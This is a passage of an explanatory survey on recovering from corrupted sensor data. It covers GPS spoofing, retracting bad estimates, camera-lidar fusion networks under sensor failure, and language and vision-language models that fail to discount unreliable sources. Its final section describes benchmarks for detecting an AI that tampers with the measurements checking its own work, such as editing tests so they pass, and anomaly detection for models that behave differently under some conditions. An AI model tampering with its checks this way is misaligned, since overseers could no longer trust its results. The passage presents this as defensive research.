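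Subtracting the fix from the position estimate leaves the error in the wheel size. The robot can estimate the wheel size as another unknown in the filter or factor graph, so that removing the fix corrects both. If separate software does the calibration, each saved estimate should include the calibration settings in use at the time, and the replay has to repeat the calibration.

A fault can leave false settings stored in a system, such as false orbital data in a GPS receiver or pixel corrections that create a false obstacle in a thermal camera's image. These can be worse than a bad position because they stay hidden until the system uses them. When designers list what to restore after a fault, they should include everything the system learned during it, even what currently looks normal.

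### Estimates already sent elsewhere

Other machines may also have used the false estimate. Aircraft broadcast their GPS position to controllers and other aircraft, so a spoofed aircraft can appear in the wrong place on their displays. A controller with radar can see the difference. In several cases in 2024, emergency beacons transmitted spoofed positions, but rescue services could still find the true position from the time and frequency at which the signal reached their satellites. A recipient without an independent measurement like these depends on the sender for a correction.

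Suppose the doorway robot tells a second robot that the doorway is clear with probability 0.9. The first robot then learns that its camera was broken and returns to 0.5. Later, the second robot sends back its own belief, which is also 0.9. If the first robot treats this as independent evidence, it will return to 0.9 because of the camera report it has retracted. This is the circular support that Doyle's system excludes, except that here it involves two robots.

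To prevent it, the robots have to send each estimate with its provenance, a list of the readings behind it. The first robot can then see that the 0.9 came from its own camera. It can also send a retraction identifying the bad reading, which the second robot can pass on to any others it has informed. Robots that are out of contact will miss the retraction, so it helps to resend it when they reconnect, or to give each shared estimate an expiry date. The false orbital data show that an expiry date is useful only if the attacker can't set it.

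Correcting an estimate does not undo actions already taken. If an aircraft has turned off its route, the crew still has to fly it back, starting from the corrected position.

### When the attack began

All of these methods except the parallel estimate require the system to decide how far back to go. An alarm shows when the system detected the fault, which may be long after it began. In the earlier example of the drifting rangefinder, the cumulative test raised an alarm about 40 readings after the drift started. An estimate saved ten readings before the alarm would already be nearly 80 centimetres wrong.

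When removing a corrupted sensor's readings, it is usually safer to go back too far than not far enough. Suppose a robot has 100 readings of a fixed distance, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the last 20 are 3 metres too long. If it removes exactly those 20, its estimate has a standard deviation of 11 centimetres. Removing the last 40 raises this only to 13 centimetres. But if it removes only the last 10, its estimate is on average 33 centimetres too long. Going back too far is riskier if the sensor was the robot's only source of information, because removing more good readings may leave it with almost nothing.

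The cumulative test's sum returns to zero often while the sensor is healthy, so the last zero before the alarm is a reasonable estimate of when the fault began. Jamming often precedes spoofing, so the moment the receiver lost its signal is a natural point to return to.

If the starting time remains uncertain, the system can average over the possible starts, as it does over possible faults or sources. In the fixed-distance example, with readings of 10.0, 10.2 and 13.0 metres in that order, the robot might use all three to assign a probability of 0.7 to an attack that began before the third reading and 0.3 to one that began before the second. The corresponding estimates are 10.1 and 10.0 metres, so the average is 10.07 metres, with a variance of 0.65. This is higher than the 0.5 for an attack known to have begun before the third reading, because the second reading may also have been false.

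For replay, the system also needs an estimate saved before the corruption began. It can keep estimates from roughly one minute ago, two minutes ago, four minutes ago, and so on. Eleven such estimates reach back about 17 hours. With this spacing, the system may have to replay up to about twice as much data as necessary.

A careful attacker may introduce the error so slowly that the readings give no useful indication of when it began. The purely inertial position in a hybrid unit still helps, since it uses no GPS readings from the flight. But the unit needs a starting position, and at an airport within a spoofing area it may take a false one from GPS before takeoff. The system then has no clean estimate to return to at any point in the flight. OPSGROUP therefore advises crews at such airports to turn off the GPS receiver before aligning the inertial units, and to enter the position by hand.

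## Neural networks and multimodal models given corrupted inputs

The retraction methods described so far need a record of what each channel contributed, which a neural network that fuses sensors usually doesn't keep. Engineers train it end to end, adjusting all its internal numbers together until the final output is accurate, without deciding what the intermediate numbers should represent. The network therefore has an explicit fault variable only if its designers add one. Without one, there is no variable to update when a mechanic reports that the camera is broken.

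### How a bad channel spreads through shared features

*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of BEVFusion, a well-known network that detects cars, pedestrians and other objects from camera and lidar data. One part of the network turns the camera images into features (numbers that summarise each area of the scene), and another does the same for the lidar data. The network places both sets of features on a map of the surroundings seen from above and joins them into one list for each square of the map. A single shared network then processes the joined lists.

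In simplified form, the first step of the shared network is

$$h=\phi(W_c f_c+W_l f_l+b).$$

Here $f_c$ and $f_l$ are the camera and lidar features for one square, $W_c$ and $W_l$ are weights learned in training, $b$ is a constant, and $\phi$ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a fault changes the camera features by $\delta$, the sum inside the brackets changes by $W_c\delta$. Later steps mix the results with one another and with those of neighbouring squares. The error can therefore reach every number the network uses to locate a car, and the network has no separate lidar estimate to use instead.

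Switching the camera off can still make the network miss a car that the lidar detects. Bayesian fusion leaves a missing camera out of the product, so the lidar's evidence keeps its full weight, but the network still receives a black image as input. Suppose one unit signals a car when the camera and lidar contributions add up to more than 3, and a car normally contributes 2 through each sensor. If the camera contributes 0, the total is only 2, so the unit misses the car even though the lidar's contribution hasn't changed. Training only on working sensors doesn't correct this.

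### What each failure costs

Researchers often measure these effects on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds real objects close to their true positions without reporting false ones.

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated several sensor failures on this data. The table gives the mAP of BEVFusion and two networks designed to cope with failures: CMT, an earlier system, and MoME, which the paper introduces.

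| Condition | BEVFusion | CMT | MoME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors working | 68.5 | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| Lidar reduced from 32 beams to 4 | 46.4 | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| Lidar covers only 120 degrees | 22.0 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| Lidar points on objects missing with probability 0.5 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| No lidar | 0.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| No cameras | 58.8 | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| Mud on the camera lenses | 64.8 | 65.0 | 65.6 |

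Of the ten detectors compared that use both cameras and lidar, six scored 0.2 or less without lidar. DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scored 34.9, so the cameras still supplied useful information. BEVFusion did worse than DETR3D even with six working cameras and a third of the lidar's normal view. Most of this loss therefore comes from how the network combines data from its sensors.

*CrossRay3D* (2025) says that one of the six, TransFusion, fails without lidar because of its two-stage design, and that another, SparseFusion, can't work if either sensor is missing. But Park and colleagues measured an mAP of 59.7 for SparseFusion without cameras. The two papers may define a missing camera differently, since Park and colleagues replaced the images with zeros, which still gave the network an input to process.

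A sensor that keeps sending bad data can do as much harm as one that stops. Essl and colleagues tested BEVFusion on MultiCorrupt, a version of nuScenes with data corrupted at three levels of severity. They measured performance with the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in an object's position, size, direction and speed. The table shows the percentage of its normal score that BEVFusion lost.

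| Corruption | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer lidar beams | 10 | 31 | 57 |
| Fog | 8 | 15 | 51 |
| Motion blur | 5 | 17 | 29 |
| Sensors misaligned in space | 17 | 30 | 40 |
| Sensors misaligned in time | 11 | 23 | 34 |

At the mild level, spatial misalignment reduced performance the most. This is a form of misattribution, because the network can place a sensor's features in the wrong squares of the map even when the sensor measures accurately.

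### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

An inaccurate detector does less harm if its stated confidence falls by the right amount. A network is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures with increasing blur, noise and other damage. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage increased. Adjusting the stated probabilities to fit undamaged pictures worked well for similar pictures but much less well for damaged ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks generally held up best, though it did not remove the problem.

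The driving scores above don't show how calibration changes. Researchers calculate mAP from detections ranked by confidence, so halving every confidence wouldn't change the ranking or the score. A detector could keep a good mAP while its probabilities are useless to a planner weighing the risk of a collision against a detour.

Park and colleagues did find a different calibration problem. They built a version of their system with three decoders, the parts of a network that turn features into detections. One used the camera, one the lidar and one both, and the system kept the result with the highest confidence. With every sensor working, this gave an mAP of 33.4, compared with 70.3 for a single decoder. They attribute the drop to training the decoders independently, which left their confidences on different scales. A system with a failing sensor therefore can't simply use the result with the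 highest confidence.

### Training with missing channels

The most common remedy is to remove channels at random during training, so that the network also learns to detect objects without them. Essl and colleagues' SB-BEVFusion also adds a fault variable with one flag for the camera and one for the lidar. If both flags are on, the network averages the two sets of features. If only one is on, the shared network receives that sensor's features unchanged. The training data mix camera-only, lidar-only and two-sensor cases.

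This raised mAP from 56.4 to 64.5 with lidar alone and from 1.1 to 20.0 with cameras alone, without lowering it when both sensors worked. The camera-only result is still poor compared with the 35.0 scored by UniBEV, an earlier network.

The method helped much less when sensors kept sending bad data. Averaged over the 15 combinations of corruption and severity, SB-BEVFusion's detection score was 53.2, compared with 52.7 for BEVFusion. The flags can help only if something sets them correctly. In severe fog the network scored 35.7, compared with 69.6 when it had only clean lidar data. If the simulated fog did not affect the lidar, as its label "camera fog" suggests, turning off the camera's flag would have nearly doubled the score.

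*MambaFusion* (2026) also used random removal, with a probability of 0.15. The resulting network kept 85 per cent of its mAP when all the cameras failed and 67 per cent when the lidar failed. These results are for complete failures, which are easier for a network to detect than plausible but wrong data.

### Choosing among expert modules

In MoME, the network selects which sensors to use for each candidate object. It starts with a fixed set of candidates, each with a position, and has three decoders, called experts. One uses the camera, one uses the lidar and one uses both. A small network called a router assigns each candidate to one expert based on the camera and lidar features around the candidate's position.

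Park and colleagues trained the experts with both sensors working. They then froze the experts and trained the router, removing the camera in a third of cases, the lidar in a third and neither in the rest. The correct choice was the lidar expert when the camera was missing, the camera expert when the lidar was missing, and the combined expert otherwise.

In tests without lidar, the router sent 92 per cent of candidates to the camera expert, and without cameras it sent all of them to the lidar expert. It also handled a partial failure that was not in its training, sending 62 per cent of candidates to the camera expert when the lidar covered only a third of the surroundings. MoME, whose router examines nearby features, kept 80.5 per cent of its normal mAP on average across the failures. CMT, which has no router, kept 78.4 per cent, and a version of MoME whose router considered the whole scene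 kept only 74.1 per cent.

The results for snow are less clear. Camera-only detectors scored between 2.0 and 5.7 in the snow test, while the best lidar-only detector scored 55.9. The router still sent 95 per cent of candidates to the combined expert and none to the lidar expert, almost exactly as in clear weather. MoME scored 63.5, so the combined expert evidently still worked in snow. But the router's choices did not show that the cameras had become nearly useless, so a robot that treated those choices as fault reports would have received no warning.

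An engineer could override the router after a fault report, which is an advantage over BEVFusion. The published tests cover missing data, mud, darkness and bad weather, but not misaligned sensors or an attacker who makes false data resemble good data. *SARFusion* (2026) makes a related criticism, that many methods concentrate on predefined corruptions or the loss of a whole sensor. Its own router combines local features with an estimate of reliability for the whole scene.

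### Learned weights and unfamiliar inputs

A network can also reduce a sensor's influence gradually by learning a reliability weight for it. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) presents ReliFusion, which does this for camera and lidar. The lidar tests limited the sensor's field of view or removed half the points on objects. In these tests, ReliFusion used the camera to find objects that BEVFusion missed. Neither test included false sensor readings.

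These weights resemble the discounts of Dempster-Shafer theory, but the network calculates them from the sensor data, so it will give an attacker's data a high weight if they look reliable. An explicit discount can instead use evidence from other sources, such as a maintenance report.

Another approach is to measure how unusual an input is. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed a score based on the features inside an image classifier. In its simplest form, it is

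$$d^2=(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu),$$

where $f$ is the list of features for the new image, $\mu$ is the average for training images of the same class, and $\Sigma$ describes how the features normally vary. This has the same form as the residual test for a Kalman filter, with the training images in place of a prediction. A large score can reveal a kind of damage that nobody simulated.

However, a score for how unusual an input is may not show whether the input is corrupted. A working camera that photographs an overturned truck may produce a high score, while a camera stuck on yesterday's image of a clear doorway may produce a low one. Park et al. and Essl et al. measured only detection scores, so their results don't show whether a high unusualness score would have warned of the failures they simulated.

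### When an image and a text disagree

A user can tell a vision-language model in words that a camera is broken, but the model won't necessarily respond correctly. The CHAI study showed with printed signs that text can override what a camera sees.

*Words or Vision* (2025) tested ten models on questions about images, paired with text that sometimes contradicted the image. The models relied too much on the text, which the paper calls "blind faith in text". But Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, found that the preference varies from model to model. For example, they showed models a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and asked either what was in the image or what was in the caption. Some models tended to report the image whichever one the question was about, and others tended to report the caption.

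Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, explain both results with a variant of Bayes' rule. They gave four fairly small models 2,765 questions for which a text and an image supported different answers, and degraded each source separately by replacing words or blurring the image. Their formula for the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's is

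$$s=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model's preference given only the question, $e_T$ is how far the text alone shifts that preference, and $e_V$ is how far the image alone shifts it. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ would both be 1 for an ideal observer whose two sources err independently.

Suppose a model has no initial preference, the text gives $e_T=3$, and the image gives $e_V=-1.5$. With weights of 0.6 for text and 1 for images, the total is 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, so the model favors the text's answer with a probability of 0.57, even though it gives images more weight. Barua and colleagues found this pattern. Two of the four models weighted images more heavily, but the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence, presumably because the answer was explicit in the text.

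They fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict the answers when both were degraded. The formula explained 80 to 86 per cent of the variation for three models and 69 per cent for the fourth. The same weights also worked for other kinds of degradation, such as blacking out part of the image.

These models therefore respond sensibly to damage that makes an image harder to read, because such an image supplies less evidence. This is not the same as having a fault variable, because a sharp image from the wrong camera supplies as much evidence as one from the right camera. The experiment also did not include any statement to the models that a source was unreliable.

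A missing image is an extreme case of corrupted input. *To See or To Please* (2026) gave nine open models blank images and distinguished between failing to detect that the image was missing and detecting it but answering anyway. The kind of failure depended strongly on the model. A model can also stick to an answer without good evidence for it. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a medical model answered 60 questions, once with the real image and once with a blank one, and was then given an argument for a different answer. It immediately switched to that answer 57 times with the real image and 53 times with the blank one.

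### Telling a model that a source is unreliable

Language models often give too little weight to information about reliability. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested this by swapping the track records of the sources in a story, so that the reliable source became the unreliable one. The swap changed Qwen3.5-27B's judgements by only 1.0 percentage point, but by 25.6 points when the prompt restated the relevant facts just before the decision. For Qwen3.6-27B, restating the facts raised the effect from 4.6 to 13.6 points. Both models had the reliability information in either case, but its position and form affected how much they used it.

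Telling a model to ignore something can also fail. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which language models graded answers. The models' grades moved towards earlier scores they had seen, even when they were told to disregard those scores. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), models received questions they could normally answer, with false information added. An instruction to correct it helped five models, but they still scored 10 to 72 per cent below their original accuracy.

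False results from tools cause the same problem. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave models false results from search engines and code-running programs, and only 4.2 per cent of the final answers warned the user. When two Qwen models adopted a false result in the code-running cases, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88 to 96 per cent of the time, so they had often noted evidence against their own answer. In *ToolGate* (2026), a wrong tool result turned a correct answer about an image into a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases. That figure is rough because another model judged which results were wrong, and two runs of its judgements disagreed on 35 per cent of cases.

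Clear information about a tool can make a large difference, though. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research system whose tools worked correctly but left out facts such as the limits of a search. In one test, models checking the system's answers accepted wrong ones 90 times out of 90, but rejected them every time when the tool output included the missing facts. The system's designers could fix the problem by changing the output's wording, but a robot's designers would first need to know what its sensor had missed.

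### Evidence shown and then withdrawn

To test whether a model can stop relying on a bad sensor reading, researchers should compare its answers in three versions of the same conversation. In the first, the model never receives the reading. In the second, it does. In the third, it receives the reading and is then told that the sensor was broken. If the fault made the reading uninformative, the model's answer in the third version should match its answer in the first.

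The size of any remaining effect is

$$R=\frac{\ell_{\text{withdrawn}}-\ell_{\text{without}}}{\ell_{\text{with}}-\ell_{\text{without}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds of the model's answer. Suppose a model gives the doorway a probability of 0.5 of being clear without the camera's report, 0.9 with it and 0.7 after hearing that the camera was broken. Then $R$ is about 0.39, so 39 per cent of the report's effect remains. Checking only that the probability fell would miss this.

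The test also needs a control, because any mention of a fault might make a model more cautious. In a fourth version, the model is told that an unrelated sensor was broken, and its answer should stay at 0.9. The correct answer also changes if the fault itself carries information. For the camera that hides obstacles, the correct answer after "clear" is 0.47 rather than 0.5.

Existing experiments cover parts of this test. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without a piece of information, holding everything else fixed, as in the first two versions. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) likewise compares grades given after a random earlier score with grades given without one.

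The most detailed evidence about withdrawal comes from language models. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) used sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted and has to give up that reading at "ran". Across 22 models, the abandoned reading still affected how the models continued later sentences, about three quarters as much as a sentence in which the man did hunt the deer.

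This happens because these models calculate an internal representation of each word as they process it, and later words can use that representation but can't change it. By the time the model processes "ran," it has already represented the deer as the thing hunted. When Ding replaced the representations of "the deer" in two large models, almost all of the effect disappeared.

Ding also tested statements that a later sentence corrected, and the old value kept influencing predictions in eight of nine models. In most of them, the influence came through words after the original statement, so removing the representations of that statement alone would not be enough. A robot has the same problem if it deletes a bad reading but keeps the map it built from that reading. *Lost with a Map* (2026) hid outdated values from models after a later message had replaced those values, and found that the originals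 still had a measurable influence several turns after the update.

Models also often fail to withdraw plans that depend on evidence they have lost. *NAQD Env* (2026) tested three open models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, on tasks in which new information made some planned actions invalid. The models withdrew at most 6 per cent of those actions. Qwen2.5-7B withdrew 15 of 372 in one part of the test, and Llama-3.1-8B withdrew none. Because the models were small, the results are weak evidence about the largest systems of 2026.

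*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) found that a Qwen model could give up an unsupported claim when it received explicit evidence against it and had "not established" as an option. The experiment selected 33 cases in which the model had made such a claim. When a tool result disqualified the original answer, the model changed all 33 claims to "not established". It changed none when the result supported the original answer, or when a result of the same format and length contained no information. The experiment didn't measure whether the old claims still influenced other answers.

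No published study seems to run the full test on camera or lidar readings, though one may exist. The closest is *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026), which gave language models correct sensor data that conflicted with what a user said. The models followed the user, and numerical sensor data had almost no more influence than chance would produce. The paper argues that this was not sensible caution about sensors, because the effect depended on the data being numerical. The withdrawal test would be uninformative for such a model, because a reading that had no effect leaves no influence to remove.

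Designers can avoid relying on the model alone by storing its evidence in a separate memory. *PACMI* (2026) applies Doyle and de Kleer's method of truth maintenance to memories written in ordinary language. However, a language model still has to determine how new evidence relates to the stored memories, and it can make mistakes.

The memory also needs information about reliability. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a Bayesian memory on sequences of contradictory reports. When every report was equally reliable, the memory did no better than keeping the latest value. When reliability varied and the memory was given the correct reliabilities, it identified the current value every time, while keeping the latest value succeeded 74.3 per cent of the time. The test was artificial and used no language model, and correct reliabilities are the hardest thing for a real robot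 to obtain.

### When every altered measurement agrees

Comparing sensors doesn't help if something has altered all of them to give the same false result. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of this problem in which an AI system tampers with the measurements meant to check its own work. For example, an AI that writes software might make the tests pass by changing them instead of fixing the program.

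One of their four datasets consists of short computer programs in which a vault initially contains a diamond. Some lines of code are meant to protect the diamond and others to steal it. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, some lines replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, and others replace the shine check and the description with versions that always give the expected answer. As a result, all three measurements indicate that the diamond is there.

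The training data include 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40 per cent of the untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive and the diamond is there. In another 10 per cent, all three are positive but the diamond is gone. So when all three measurements are positive in an untrusted program, they are wrong one time in five, and a vote among them can't identify those cases.

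The detector has to learn to recognize tampering without being told where the diamond is in the untrusted programs. This is difficult because "the diamond is in the vault" and "all the measurements will be positive" both fit the trusted programs perfectly, so ordinary training may produce either rule. Roger and colleagues hope to use what the model has already learned about the code, since a model that can predict the result of a tampered measurement may also represent the tampering that caused it.

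The researchers judge a detector by how often it scores a randomly chosen real success higher than a randomly chosen fake one. Random guessing would do this half the time. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. The discrepancies were also artificial, because the researchers wrote them into the data instead of training an AI that tampered on its own.

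Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later studied a related problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They looked for unusual patterns inside language models that behave differently under particular conditions. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They suggest that these methods may be good enough when little is at stake. In the vault, such a detector might also mistake a new but legitimate way of protecting the diamond for tampering.
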